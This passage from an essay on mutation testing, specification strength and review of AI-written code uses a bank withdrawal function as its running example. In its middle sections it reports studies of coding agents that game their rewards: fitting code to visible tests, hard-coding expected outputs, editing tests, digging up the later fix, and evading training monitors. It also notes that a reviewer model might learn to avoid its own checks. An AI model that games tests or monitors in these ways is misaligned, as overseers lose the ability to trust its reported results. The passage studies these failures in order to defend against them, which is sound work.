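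In *DafnyCert*, Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a definition. A specification is strong if it allows exactly one result for every permitted input, and weak if it allows more than one for some permitted input. To prove weakness, their tool finds a mutant that still passes verification and an input for which the mutant and the original return different results. To prove strength, it has Dafny prove that any two results allowed for the same input must be equal.

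One of their examples calculates how many extra rungs a ladder needs so that no step is too long. Its postcondition requires only that the answer is not negative, so a mutant that always returns 0 also passes verification. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462. The benchmark containing this specification had labelled it strong.

Many other labels in that benchmark were also wrong. A language model had written the specifications, and in files with a single method, 70.2% of those labelled strong were weak. The human labels in a second benchmark were more accurate. Silva and colleagues disagreed with 20 of 218, and in 19 of those cases people had labelled a weak specification as strong.

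They also describe an earlier case that closely resembles the loss of an unwritten requirement. IronFleet, a formally verified distributed system, carried out a repeated request only once, but its specification did not require this. Researchers made a small change that disabled this protection, and the program still passed verification. In a bank, such a fault could charge a customer twice.

A team can also test a specification before any code exists. Lahiri describes a method that starts with correct pairs of inputs and outputs, then uses a tool to alter the outputs. The specification should accept the correct pairs and reject the altered ones. Lahiri calls accepting the correct pairs soundness and rejecting the altered ones completeness. Staats and colleagues use the two words the opposite way for oracles.

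One specification for finding the common elements of two lists required the result to contain only elements that appear in both lists, with no duplicates. Experts had labelled it strong, but an empty result always satisfies it. The specification should also have required the result to include every element common to both lists.

If the specification for `withdraw` mentioned the balance but not the log, this technique would reveal the gap, because M6 would still pass verification. It might not reveal a missing rule about negative amounts. If the specification has a precondition that the amount is positive, the verifier checks only positive amounts, so M1 passes and isn't counted as evidence that the specification is weak.

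Some specifications are also deliberately weak, such as those that allow results in any order. And a strong specification can be wrong. If it requires `can_withdraw` to return true exactly when `amount < balance`, it allows only one result for each input, but it prevents customers from emptying their accounts.

### A banking specification with a proved invariant

Farchi (2026), in *Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, used ChatGPT to develop a simulation of transfers between bank accounts. Farchi wrote the specification in ordinary language with some mathematics, had the model look for ambiguities and prove an invariant, and left the generated code unread. The invariant was that a transfer never changes the total amount of money:

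Σ *B*′(*a*) = Σ *B*(*a*)

Here *B*(*a*) is the balance of account *a* before the transfer, *B*′(*a*) is the balance afterwards, and the sums run over all accounts. The proof is short because the amount subtracted from one account equals the amount added to another. When Farchi added scheduled transfers, the program grew from 106 to 265 lines, but the invariant stayed the same. The program checked the invariant before and after each transfer.

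An invariant may hold in every run only because no run included a case that could break it. Farchi therefore asked the model which cases the simulation should cover. Its list included successful and failed transfers, different users and accounts, every stage of a scheduled transfer, and several transfers in one step. The program reported full coverage of the list, but the same model had proposed the list and written the code that measured coverage.

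The invariant also leaves some serious faults undetected. Like Meyer's equation, it holds even for negative amounts, which the written rules for a one-time transfer did not exclude. A transfer of −50 would take 50 from the recipient and give it to the sender. A later version in the formal notation Z ruled this out by declaring the amount a positive whole number. The proof also assumes that the two accounts are different, which the specification never requires. If a program read both balances before updating either, a transfer from an account to itself could create money.

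The Z version also had a gap, because the model had left out the rule that the source account must belong to the user making the transfer. The specification therefore allowed users to take money from other people's accounts. The proof could not reveal this, because stealing money doesn't change the total. A mutant that deleted an ownership check from the program would survive a check of the invariant for the same reason. Farchi noticed the omission while reading the specification and restored the rule. But nobody proved that the generated code follows the specification, so the program may still not check who owns the account.

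## What happens when agents are rewarded for passing tests or killing mutants

Premise 7 is that the measure still works once agents optimise for it. A team that inspects surviving mutants only to learn about its tests puts no pressure on the agent. But if the team accepts work only above a certain mutation score, or a developer trains a model to raise that score, the agent has a reason to find the easiest way to a high score.

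An agent that can see T1 and T2 could write a version of `withdraw` that handles their amounts and little else. If it can edit the tests, it could loosen a failing assertion. If it earns credit for killing mutants, it could write a test that requires the exact text "insufficient funds", which would kill any mutant that changes the wording but protect nothing the bank cares about. Researchers have directly measured such overfitting and test tampering. The evidence about worthless mutant-killing tests is less direct and comes from studies that use mutants to train models.

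### Code that fits only the visible tests

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, asked agents to build 30 programs, ranging from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which checks one feature. Hidden tests combine the same features without adding requirements. For a finished program *c*, the gap is

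Δ(*c*) = *s*_val(*c*) − *s*_test(*c*)

where *s*_val is the share of visible tests that *c* passes and *s*_test is the share of hidden ones.

Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but the gaps were often large, especially for big programs. The 90th percentile of the gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. The worst gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000, though size is only a rough guide (R² = 0.21). Stronger models had smaller gaps, so current agents may do better than the ones studied, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2-Codex.

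Deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent had built features that worked separately but not together, or had missed edge cases. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping rows could not use columns from joined tables. A bank program could fail in the same way if `withdraw` wrote to one log and the monthly statement read from another. Separate tests of the two parts would pass, and only a test that withdraws 30 and then prints the statement would fail.

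The clearest exploit was a C "compiler" that stored the expected outputs of the visible tests. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept whichever program scored higher on the visible tests, so it discarded the real compiler.

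Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but their formula doesn't separate agents that exploit the tests from agents that can't make the features work together. They also added visible tests that combine features. On the SQL database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, and 9 points is about one of the task's 11 hidden tests. The gap rose by 25 points on the C compiler and hardly changed on several other tasks. Better tests therefore help when the agent could have done the work but had no signal to do it.

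Another case involves no cheating and closely resembles the missing guard in `withdraw`. Claude Opus 4.6 had written a 186,000-line C compiler under human supervision, using a suite of over 900 test programs to check it. Zhao and colleagues found that the compiler passed 97.8% of their visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Almost all of the difference came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, such as one that passes three arguments to a function with two parameters. The suite used during development contained only valid programs, so it never rewarded the agent for rejecting bad input. As with other missing code, a mutation analysis of the finished compiler would not have revealed that these checks were missing either.

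Longer runs didn't reliably close the gap. An earlier version of the study, on code for graphics processors, found that self-review didn't reliably help either. In 78.5% of baseline runs, the agent improved the score it could see without speeding up the full workload. When the agent occasionally reviewed its own progress for signs of cheating, the rate fell to 61.5% at one review frequency but didn't improve at two others. On a second set of tasks, a review after each apparent improvement raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%.

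### Changing the tests or finding the answer

*Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) describes ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests contradict the written specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Some agents passed by modifying the tests or interfering with how the tests compared results.

Ordinary training tasks give agents similar opportunities. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) reviewed what one of its models did while fixing bugs in real projects and sorted the suspicious behaviour into seven categories. The model passed the tests in 60.0% of all runs.

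| Behaviour | Share of runs | Runs with this behaviour that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the code to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history for the later fix | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Choosing a patch based on how the grader might work | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Changing how or where the tests run | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking for information about the fix in outside sources | 7.0% | 61.7% |
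| Retrieving the finished solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Changing the tests or their expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |

These categories are broad. In one example of changing the tests, an agent added a separate test file to reproduce the bug, which a human developer might do for good reasons. The low pass rates for tampering also don't prove that it is ineffective, because agents may tamper mainly on tasks they can't solve. The researchers had already removed later commits from the project histories and blocked network access where a task didn't need it, but when agents retrieved the solution, their pass rate was still 12 points above average.

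They then added a monitor to the training process. It reads the record of each run and lowers the reward for suspicious steps. After each training interval, a reviewing agent looks for new tricks to add to its list. On three benchmarks, the average share of attempts that passed using a monitored shortcut fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, while the share that passed without one rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. The total pass rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so a team that looked only at test results would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse.

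These figures also count as cheating only what the monitor flags, so a trick it doesn't recognise counts as honest work. The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves, and that developers have to keep updating the checks on the model.

### Cheating in teams of agents

A single sentence about acceptance can make agents much more likely to cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that each had one faulty test. The agents could submit correct code that failed this test or report the fault, but the instructions prohibited writing code that passed it. When agents based on GPT-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% broke this rule.

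In teams that shared a record of accepted and rejected submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to one line in the teams' instructions, which told agents that their code would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. Single agents given the same line cheated in 30 of 68 cases. Promising agents that any tests above a required mutation score will be accepted would create similar conditions, though Vaid's experiments were about passing tests, not killing mutants.

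### Training data that rewards wrong fixes

An agent can also learn bad habits from tests without trying to cheat them. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, checked how often the tests in training and benchmark tasks accept a wrong patch. For 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, language models tried to write patches that passed the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan counted a task as hackable if a patch passed but behaved differently from the developers' fix on at least one input.

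With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 22.4% of the tasks were hackable. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, 57.8% were, or 32.0% if the model could not see part of the real fix. Not every difference is a fault, though. Only 21.8% of tasks had Sonnet 5.5 patches that differed on an input mentioned in the bug report.

The audit of real training data is more relevant to ordinary work, because nobody had asked those agents to cheat. Rajan examined runs used to train an open coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B. The model's developers had kept each run because its patch passed the tests. Of 873 patches worded differently from the correct fix, 19.4% also gave a different result on a case described in the bug report. No person labelled the patches, but an AI reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong, and other AI reviews put the share between 6.4% and 10.5%.

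One of the wrong patches removed two security checks from a login service, one that the connection is encrypted and one that the request uses an allowed signature method. The patch passed the tests, so the training data included it as an example of good work.

Repairing such tests is difficult. When a language model wrote tests to block the wrong fixes, 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result failed on the correct fix. Another model judged whether the new tests worked, but running them confirmed only 31 of the 61 positive verdicts that could be checked that way. Rajan eventually produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes by requiring each test to pass on the correct program and fail on the wrong one.

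Rajan also used a form of mutation to find weak graders before an agent could exploit them. For 40 scientific tasks, a program altered the correct results in known ways, such as adding noise or replacing values, and submitted the altered results to each task's real grader. Five graders accepted results that were clearly wrong. Agents told to look for weaknesses had failed to exploit any of the four graders they finished testing.

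### Rewarding each test for new kills

Developers can use mutants as part of the reward when they train a model to write tests. A simple reward, such as one point per kill, would encourage many copies of the same test. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MIST-RL*, avoid this by giving credit only for mutants that no earlier test has killed. The model writes tests one at a time, and each new test has one of three outcomes:

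1. If the test fails on the original program, the model receives a large penalty and the sequence ends.
2. If it passes but kills no new mutant, the model receives a penalty that grows with the number of tests already written.
3. If it kills at least one new mutant, the model receives α·*Q* + β·Δ.

Here Δ is the sum of the weights of the newly killed mutants, *Q* scores the kind of assertion used, and α and β set the balance between them. Mutants in more complex code have higher weights. *Q* is capped so that the model can't keep raising it by adding assertions.

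For `withdraw`, T1 would earn credit for M5 and M7, and T2 for M3. Another test that withdraws 40 would kill only M5 and M7 again, so it would earn a penalty. T3, which asserts nothing, would also earn a penalty. A test that withdraws the full 100 would earn credit for M4.

On the benchmark HumanEval+, this training raised the share of mutants killed from 45.5% to 74.0% and reduced the average number of tests from 7.6 to 6.1. Without the rule that only new kills count, the share was 65.1%. Without the growing penalty, the model wrote 14.2 tests on average.

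Training raised the tests' mutation score by 28.5 points but improved their ability to recognise correct programs much less. When the tests had to pick the best of ten candidate programs for each HumanEval+ problem, the chosen program was correct for 48.8% of problems, compared with 45.7% before training. That is a gain of five problems out of 164. With 20 candidates, the gain was two problems.

The choice of mutation operators also determines which behaviors the model learns to test. The six families in MIST-RL change arithmetic, comparisons, logic, assignments, constants and signs. None deletes a statement, so the training would contain no mutants like M1, which lacks the guard, or M6, which lacks the log entry. But the tool alters text constants, so the model could earn credit for a test that requires the exact wording of an error message.

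In *Ockhamareto*, Huang, Harman and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write the whole test suite at once. The model receives a bonus only if no other suite in the same batch beats its suite on either quality score or number of tests while at least matching it on the other. The reward excludes coverage, because rewarding it would encourage assertions that run a line without checking its result. In their main comparison, the model killed 49.9% of mutants with an average of 2.6 tests, while their version of MIST-RL killed 31.3% with an average of 4.7.

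Its suites also rejected more of the wrong programs that people had submitted to programming contests, 44.6% against 32.4%. This is better evidence of real value than killing synthetic mutants. However, on four of the five benchmarks, a smaller share of its tests passed on the correct program than of MIST-RL's. On one of these four, made from large open-source projects, 57.6% of its tests passed, compared with 85.0% of MIST-RL's. The quality score gives four times as much weight to killing mutants as to passing on the correct program, which might explain the difference.

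### A reward for rejecting wrong patches

Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, trained a model both to fix bugs and to test its own fixes. For each attempt, the reward works as follows:

1. The agent writes a patch and a test for it.
2. A set of fixed rules and a separate language model create variants of the patch with altered behaviour, such as a shifted boundary or a missing effect.
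3. The system runs the project's real tests, which the agent can't see, on these variants and on the agent's other attempts at the same bug. It keeps only the programs that fail, so that the agent earns nothing for rejecting a variant that may be correct.
4. The agent's test runs on each remaining program. A detection counts only if an assertion fails, and a crash earns no credit.
5. The system scores the test and combines this with the result for the patch.

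If *S* is the set of wrong programs and *K* the subset that the test detects, the score for the test is

*V* = |*K*| / |*S*| + 0.5·[*K* = *S*] + *h*

The bracket equals 1 if the test detects every wrong program and 0 otherwise. The last term, *h*, is −0.5 if the test accepts a wrong patch by the agent, −0.25 if it rejects a correct one, and 0 if its verdict is right. The total reward is

*R* = 3·*C* + *V* + 0.4·*E* + 0.2·*P*

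where *C* is 1 for a correct patch and 0 for a wrong one. *E* and *P* are smaller scores for where the agent edits and whether it reproduces the bug first. All the terms other than *C* can differ by at most 2.6 between two attempts, so a correct patch always earns more than a wrong one, however many variants the test kills.

During training, each detected variant also gives one unit of credit, which the system divides among the assertions that detected it. An assertion that repeats another therefore gets less credit than one that detects a variant the others miss.

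In ablations, the researchers removed one part of the method at a time to measure how much each contributed. They tested on 270 bugs held out from training.

| Training reward | Bugs fixed at the first attempt | Accepted patches that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| None (the model only imitated earlier runs) | 35.2% | 26.8% |
| Correct patches only | 39.6% | 28.5% |
| Full reward without mutants | 38.1% | 29.5% |
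| Full reward, with credit for crashes | 39.6% | 33.0% |
| Full reward, with rule-made variants only | 40.4% | 35.0% |
| Full reward without credit per assertion | 40.7% | 38.4% |
| Full reward | 43.0% | 41.7% |

Removing the mutants had the largest effect, though 4.9 points is only 13 bugs. Crediting crashes made the agent's tests clearly less reliable, which fits the earlier finding that many mutants cause errors before a test reaches an assertion. The median test had no assertions before this stage of training and 11 after it.

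Even with the full reward, more than half of the patches that the agent's tests accepted were wrong. Giving less weight to correct patches raised the last column slightly, to 43.2%, but the agent then fixed only 38.9% of the bugs.

The trained agent's tests rejected 91% of variants made with operators used in training, 84% of those made with operators kept out of training, 79% of variants from an unfamiliar model, and 74% of real wrong fixes by other systems. The training carried over to real mistakes, but the score on familiar mutants overstated how often the tests caught those mistakes by 17 points.

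### Tests that kill mutants but protect nothing

A test can detect every wrong program by rejecting everything. Mohsin and colleagues penalize rejecting a correct patch to discourage this, but the penalty is small. By their formula, a test that always fails would score 1 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 1.25 when the patch is correct, close to the 1.5 for a perfect test. Training apparently didn't teach the agent to do this, because its tests accepted more correct patches after training than before (80% against 72% on the same set of patches).

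Tests that require incidental details are harder to exclude. In a separate measurement, the trained agent's tests rejected 22% of correct alternative fixes. Some of these tests may have been wrong, while others probably required one way of fixing the bug. When Mohsin and colleagues also penalised individual assertions that rejected a correct alternative, the share rejected fell to 16% and the agent fixed slightly more bugs.

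This penalty requires correct alternative programs that differ in incidental details. For `withdraw`, a version with a differently worded error message would penalize the test that requires "insufficient funds". But if somebody mistakenly labelled a version without the log entry as correct, it would also penalize a test that checks for the entry. The training studies use existing tests to determine which programs are correct, and an unwritten requirement may not have one.

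### Which defences survive optimisation

Some defences have results from agents under pressure to score well, while others are only proposals or have indirect support.

| Defence | Evidence | How an agent could still gain |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Measured as a way to expose overfitting | By exploiting gaps in the hidden tests or finding the answers |
| Monitoring the agent's actions | Measured during training | By using shortcuts that the monitor misses |
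| Penalty for rejecting correct alternatives | Measured in one training experiment | By insisting on details that all the alternatives share |
| Fresh mutants drawn after submission | Proposed, with indirect evidence | By recording every detail of current behaviour |
| Mutants of the parent version | Proposed as a defence against optimisation | By preserving old behaviour that ought to change |
| Separate authors for code and tests | Partly measured | By fitting the code to the tester's feedback |

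Hidden tests stop an agent from copying expected results if it can't access them. *Who Grades the Agent?* recommends separating the grader from the agent's code. Of the frameworks it compares, only its own, SplitBench, has a design that prevents the agent's code from forging results or interfering with other test cases. None of them fully prevents an agent from misusing its legitimate access. Each reported failure also reveals something about the hidden tests, so reusing them for many rounds of feedback makes them less hidden.

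The case for fresh mutants is partly statistical. Suppose a finished test kills all of *M* mutants drawn at random from some source. With 95% confidence, the share of mutants from that source that would survive is then at most

1 − 0.05^(1/*M*)

For eight mutants this limit is 31%, and getting it below 5% takes 59 mutants. The formula assumes that the test was finished before anyone drew the mutants. If the agent has revised the test until it killed all eight, the limit no longer applies, so a team would draw new ones after submission. None of these training studies compared fresh mutants with a fixed set. The drop from 91% to 84% on unfamiliar operators suggests that fresh mutants would give a more accurate score if they also came from new operators.

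However, fresh mutants don't expose a test that records every output of the current program. Such a test kills new mutants as easily as old ones, and it will fail at the next legitimate change. To catch it, a team would need to combine fresh mutants with correct alternative versions of the program or have a person review the tests.

If the mutants come from the parent version, an agent can't raise the score by deleting an untested guard. But it can still earn credit by preserving the parent's mistakes, and it has a reason to resist a requested change that makes old tests fail. None of these training studies based rewards on mutants of the parent version.

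Having one agent write the code and another write the tests removes the easiest way to make the two agree. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes an exploratory version of this setup. The tester can run the program but can't read its source, and the coder can't see the test files. Only the tester can approve the final version. But the tester can also rewrite or remove its earlier tests, so if both agents were rewarded for finishing, they could still reach agreement by weakening the tests.

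Mohsin and colleagues provide some evidence that a separate tester helps. When they had the untrained model write the patches and used the trained model's tests to choose among them, the share of bugs fixed rose from 31.9% to 36.5%. The gain came from better tests, though, and the experiment didn't reward the two models for working against each other.

The coder and the tester also need separate sources of information. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review of the field, notes that a checker that consults an independent source adds evidence even if it uses the same model. For `withdraw`, that source could be the program that prints the monthly statements. A tester that has read that program has a reason to check the log, so a coder that needs the tester's approval has to keep the log entry.

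## Whether the method saves human attention

Premise 8 is that the method takes less human attention than reading the code. It doesn't cover computing time, which limits how often the analysis can run, although a team can shorten the wait by paying for more machines.

### Computing time

A mutation run repeats the tests for every mutant. With *N* mutants and tests that take *t* minutes, it needs up to

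*N* × *t*

minutes of machine time, plus any time for rebuilding the program. Killed mutants usually take less, but every survivor has to pass all the tests.

If the bank's whole code base yields 20,000 mutants and its test suite takes ten minutes, a full run takes 200,000 minutes, or about 139 days on one machine. Using 139 machines would shorten the wait to a day but use just as much machine time. If the tool mutates only the code an agent has just changed, there might be 40 mutants with one minute of relevant tests each, for a total of 40 minutes. Mutating the lines of the parent version that the agent removed or rewrote might take another 40 minutes.

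The long running time is a real obstacle. *Incremental mutation testing in the Bitcoin Core* (Garcia, 2026) reports that a weekly run on selected files of Bitcoin's main software takes over 30 hours. Trail of Bits' *Mutation testing comes to DAML* (2026) recommends running the analysis nightly or weekly rather than at every commit. A team on this schedule still benefits at every change, because the tests it writes to close the gaps found by the slow run become part of the ordinary suite.

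The order in which mutants are tried matters too. Trail of Bits built a tool that tries drastic changes first, such as disabling a whole line, and skips subtler changes to that line if the tests still pass after the drastic one. Such a tool would report M1, M4 and M6 for `withdraw`. It would skip M2 and M8, because they alter the comparison in the guard that M1 removes. This shortens the list, but nobody would be asked about withdrawals of zero until a new test had killed M1.

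If a language model writes the tests, running the model adds to the cost. *Test vs Mutant* (2026) cites earlier work in which immediately checking each new test against its mutant used up to 7.29 times as many tokens. Its method therefore postpones this check until the next round.

### How Google reduced the list

Google had to solve the problem of scale before coding agents existed. By 2021, more than 24,000 of its developers had used the mutation system that Petrović and colleagues describe. The system limits the number of mutants in three ways:

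- It mutates only lines that a change adds or modifies and that tests execute, with at most one mutant per line.
- It skips code where developers have found mutants unhelpful, such as logging calls, time limits and configuration flags.
- It favours the mutation operators that have produced surviving and useful mutants in similar code.

In a sample of 5,000 changes, conventional mutation would have produced a median of 820 mutants per change. Allowing only one mutant per line reduced this to 77, and also skipping code where mutants would be unhelpful reduced it to 7. Over six years, the share of reported mutants that developers considered helpful rose from 15% to 89%. Choosing mutation operators by their past performance made reviewers almost 50% more likely to ask for a mutant to be dealt with.

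Petrović and colleagues estimate that resolving a mutant takes several minutes. If one in eight of the 820 mutants survived, as in Google's data overall, a developer would have to judge about 100, which would take more than eight hours at five minutes each. With the filters, the median change had two surviving mutants, which would take about ten minutes.

These figures don't settle whether premise 8 is true, though they do make the method look practical. The 89% covers only the mutants on which developers gave explicit feedback, about 3% of those they saw. More importantly, the people judging the mutants had written the change or were reviewing it anyway. The ten minutes don't include the time they spent reading the code, and someone who hadn't read it might need longer.

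The filters would also hide the log entry in `withdraw` if an agent moved it into a function called `log_withdrawal`, because Google's system skips any call to a function whose name starts with "log". Such cases seem to be rare, since the researchers checked 100 pieces of code that this rule had excluded and agreed with 99 of the exclusions. Trail of Bits' *Mutation Testing (mewt/muton)*, a set of instructions for agents, similarly ranks a survivor in a fee calculation above one in a log line, so the bank would have to tell the agent that its log matters more than usual.

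### Mutants in audits and coding sessions

Security auditors use surviving mutants to decide where to look. During an audit of the blockchain protocol Arkis, a tool disabled a line that copied a user-supplied value, and no test failed. Trail of Bits' engineers investigated and found that the function trusted this value instead of checking how many tokens had been transferred. Attackers could have used the flaw to drain funds (Trail of Bits, *Use mutation testing to find the bugs your tests don't catch*, 2025).

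The mutant pointed to a poorly tested line, and the auditors found the flaw by studying the code. The mutant did not reproduce the flaw itself, which was a missing check, because a tool can't delete a check that was never written. The method saved attention here by directing the auditors' reading, not by replacing it. At the bank, a surviving mutant in `withdraw` might likewise lead someone to notice that the function has never enforced the daily limit of 500.

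Arkis is also a success story that the auditing company chose to publish, and the company doesn't say how many other survivors its engineers investigated without result. The company gives a fuller count for its later test of a published stablecoin project, in which seven of the highest-priority mutants survived. Three were equivalent or in unreachable code, and four revealed missing tests. None led to a bug, and sorting them took minutes.

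An agent can do the first sorting when the list of surviving mutants is longer. Trail of Bits' *Trailmark turns code into graphs* (2026) describes a tool that maps which functions call which, so Claude can check whether outside input reaches a mutated line. In a library for the digital signature scheme Ed448, 45 of 583 mutants survived. Claude classified 33 as equivalent, which left 12 for people to deal with. The company does not report an independent check of the 33 classifications.

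For `withdraw`, such a map would show that the website and the mobile app both reach the function, which is a good reason not to dismiss M1. It might not connect M6 with the monthly statements, because a program can read the stored log without calling `withdraw`.

Developers also use mutants as feedback while an agent is working. *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026) describes a dashboard for which an agent wrote all the tests with little supervision. One file had 100% statement coverage but 13 surviving mutants. It had no tests of its own, and its coverage came from a broad test that ran the code without checking its results. The agent was good at analysing the surviving mutants and planning better tests. The developer still started the mutation runs by hand because they used a lot of resources, and concluded that even with such checks, people still need to be involved to some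 extent.

*MuMuTestUp* (2026) automates more of this work. One agent adds a comment to each mutated line giving the status of its mutants, then writes instructions for strengthening the assertions. This should help with M6, where T1 needs one more assertion, but the agent cannot determine whether the bank wants the log entry.

It is unclear how much agents gain from mutants. Egashira and colleagues noticed that some agents writing tests for TestSuiteBench created mutants without being told to. GPT-5.6 Sol created none and still achieved a higher mutation score than DeepSeek V4 Flash. These are different models, so the comparison doesn't show whether mutants would have helped Sol.

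### What people still have to do

Even when agents sort the results, somebody has to take responsibility for deciding which surviving mutants matter. Garcia analysed eight proposed changes to Bitcoin Core and reported at most seven survivors for each. Garcia chose by hand which tests to run and spent a lot of time checking that the survivors were neither equivalent nor pointless before reporting them. For four of the changes, Garcia reported exactly one mutant, and all four authors welcomed and addressed it. The authors needed little time because Garcia had already done this checking.

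People also have to settle undecided requirements. Trail of Bits' post on DAML, a language for contracts, gives the example of a payment that a buyer and a seller must both approve. One mutant lets the seller release the money alone, and it survives a test suite with full coverage because the only test has both parties approve. Deciding whether both approvals are necessary requires knowing the agreement rather than the code.

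The five survivors of `withdraw` can be put to the bank in the same way:

- May a customer withdraw a negative amount? (M1)
- May a customer withdraw zero? (M2)
- May a customer withdraw the whole balance? (M4)
- Must every withdrawal appear in the log? (M6)
- Can an amount be smaller than 1? (M8)

A bank employee could probably answer most of these questions in a few minutes, but only somebody who knows where the statements come from could answer the one about the log. A programmer can read the whole function in about a minute, so for one change to one short function, reading it takes less time than answering the questions.

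When a test fails on a later change, a person must check whether the change in behaviour was intended. At Meta this took minutes per case, but only 8 of 41 contacts with engineers led to a confirmed fault.

The advantage of the questions is that the answers last, because the team turns them into tests. Suppose answering them takes *q* minutes once, dealing with failed tests takes *c* minutes per later change, and reading takes *r* minutes per change. After *n* changes, the mutants have cost *q* + *cn* minutes and reading has cost *rn*. If *r* is greater than *c*, the mutants are cheaper once

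*n* > *q* / (*r* − *c*)

With *q* = 30, *c* = 2 and *r* = 5, they take less time in total than reading once there are more than ten changes. Over a chain of 20 requests, as in BOBA-Bench, they would take 70 minutes and reading would take 100. However, new code brings new survivors, so the team has to spend part of *q* again whenever an agent adds or rewrites a lot of code.

Premise 8 is therefore plausible for code that has a stable purpose and that agents change often, but doubtful for new code, where every surviving mutant raises a new question. None of these projects timed people on both tasks, so the values of *q*, *c* and *r* are unknown.

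### How much people read now

The comparison also depends on how carefully people read AI-written code now. Bodkin and colleagues examined pull requests to open-source AI research projects and found that someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of those without signs of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when they weighted the results by contributor, so it may reflect who submits the code. For "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents, the rate was below 30%.

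Reviewing AI-written code seems to take people more effort than reviewing human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds when the code was AI-written. It also cites a study that found many AI-written pull requests receive no review.

Reviewers also divide their time differently when code is AI-written. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) asked 239 reviewers to rank eight activities by the time they take. Running the code rose from an average rank of 5.98 for human-written changes to 4.91 for AI-written ones, while writing feedback fell in rank. Mutation testing might suit these reviewers, since each surviving mutant suggests a case to run, such as a withdrawal of −50.

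Reading less code has not clearly led to more bug fixes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that had introduced a "2x mandate". Within seven days of an AI-written change, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix than after other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so these authors may simply have been busier. The study calls the result suggestive because it could not link fixes to particular files. It also tracked only the 14 days after each change, and the bank might not discover a missing log entry until it printed the next monthly statements.

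### OpenAI's code reviewer

Another way to save attention is to have a model read each change and alert a person only when it finds a problem. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer that OpenAI uses on all its internal pull requests, which can search the whole project and run code. GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms with these abilities than when it saw only the change, and further training on code review improved the results.

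OpenAI accepted that the reviewer would miss some faults in return for fewer false alarms, because developers ignore a tool that wastes their time. The aim is to choose comments that maximise

*P*(correct) × *C*_saved − *C*_check − *P*(incorrect) × *C*_false

where *C*_saved is the cost of the fault avoided, *C*_check the cost of checking the comment, and *C*_false the damage from a false alarm. Suppose there is a 20% chance that deleting the log entry from `withdraw` is a mistake, and that correcting a month of statements would take 100 hours. If a check and a false alarm cost an hour each, the expected benefit is 20 − 1 − 0.8, or 18.2 hours. A doubtful comment about a serious loss can be worth making, whereas a correct comment about wording may not be. The same calculation could help a team decide which surviving mutants to show people.

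The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that OpenAI's Codex had written entirely in the cloud, and 46% of those comments led the author to change the code. On human-written pull requests, 53% of comments led to a change. By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day, and over 80% of reactions to its comments were positive.

These numbers show that developers find the comments useful, but they don't measure how many faults the reviewer misses. The test for missed faults used problems that people had already identified, and with little compute the reviewer found fewer of them in Codex's code than in human-written code. Cuadron and Gupta's results are another reason for caution, since the agents they tested as reviewers were right only 53% of the time.

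Trębacz and colleagues also acknowledge the risk that teams may treat a clean review as proof that the code is safe. Another risk they acknowledge is that the same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so it might learn to avoid its own checks. They have seen no clear sign of such avoidance, but they can measure it only indirectly.

In a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz adds that people have already begun to rely on the reviewer. Checking a comment can also take longer than expected. Trębacz once took an hour to find that a seemingly wrong comment was right, even though the code was familiar.

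In the rewritten `withdraw`, a reviewer of this kind could notice the deleted log line, search for code that reads the log and find the program that prints the statements. It could then explain the consequence, which a surviving mutant doesn't show. But it might not mention the log, and a person then couldn't tell whether it had considered it. M6 appears on the list of survivors even if no model recognises its importance, unless a filter removes it. A test for M6 also stays in the suite, unlike a review comment, which applies to one change.

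### Whether somebody must understand the code

All these methods let people read less code, but people disagree about how much less. Willison (2026), a developer who writes about AI tools, argues that the key skill is verifying changes confidently, and that looking over every line "has never been the most effective way to validate a change". The guard in `withdraw` supports this view, because calling the function with −50 shows at once whether the guard works. The difficulty is thinking to try −50, which M1 suggests.

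Another proposal combines mutation testing with a rule that no agent may edit both the code and its tests in the same task. One task might be to write a failing test for a missing feature, and another to make that test pass. Agents also write property-based tests, and a more trusted but less capable model inspects all the tests and the surviving mutants.

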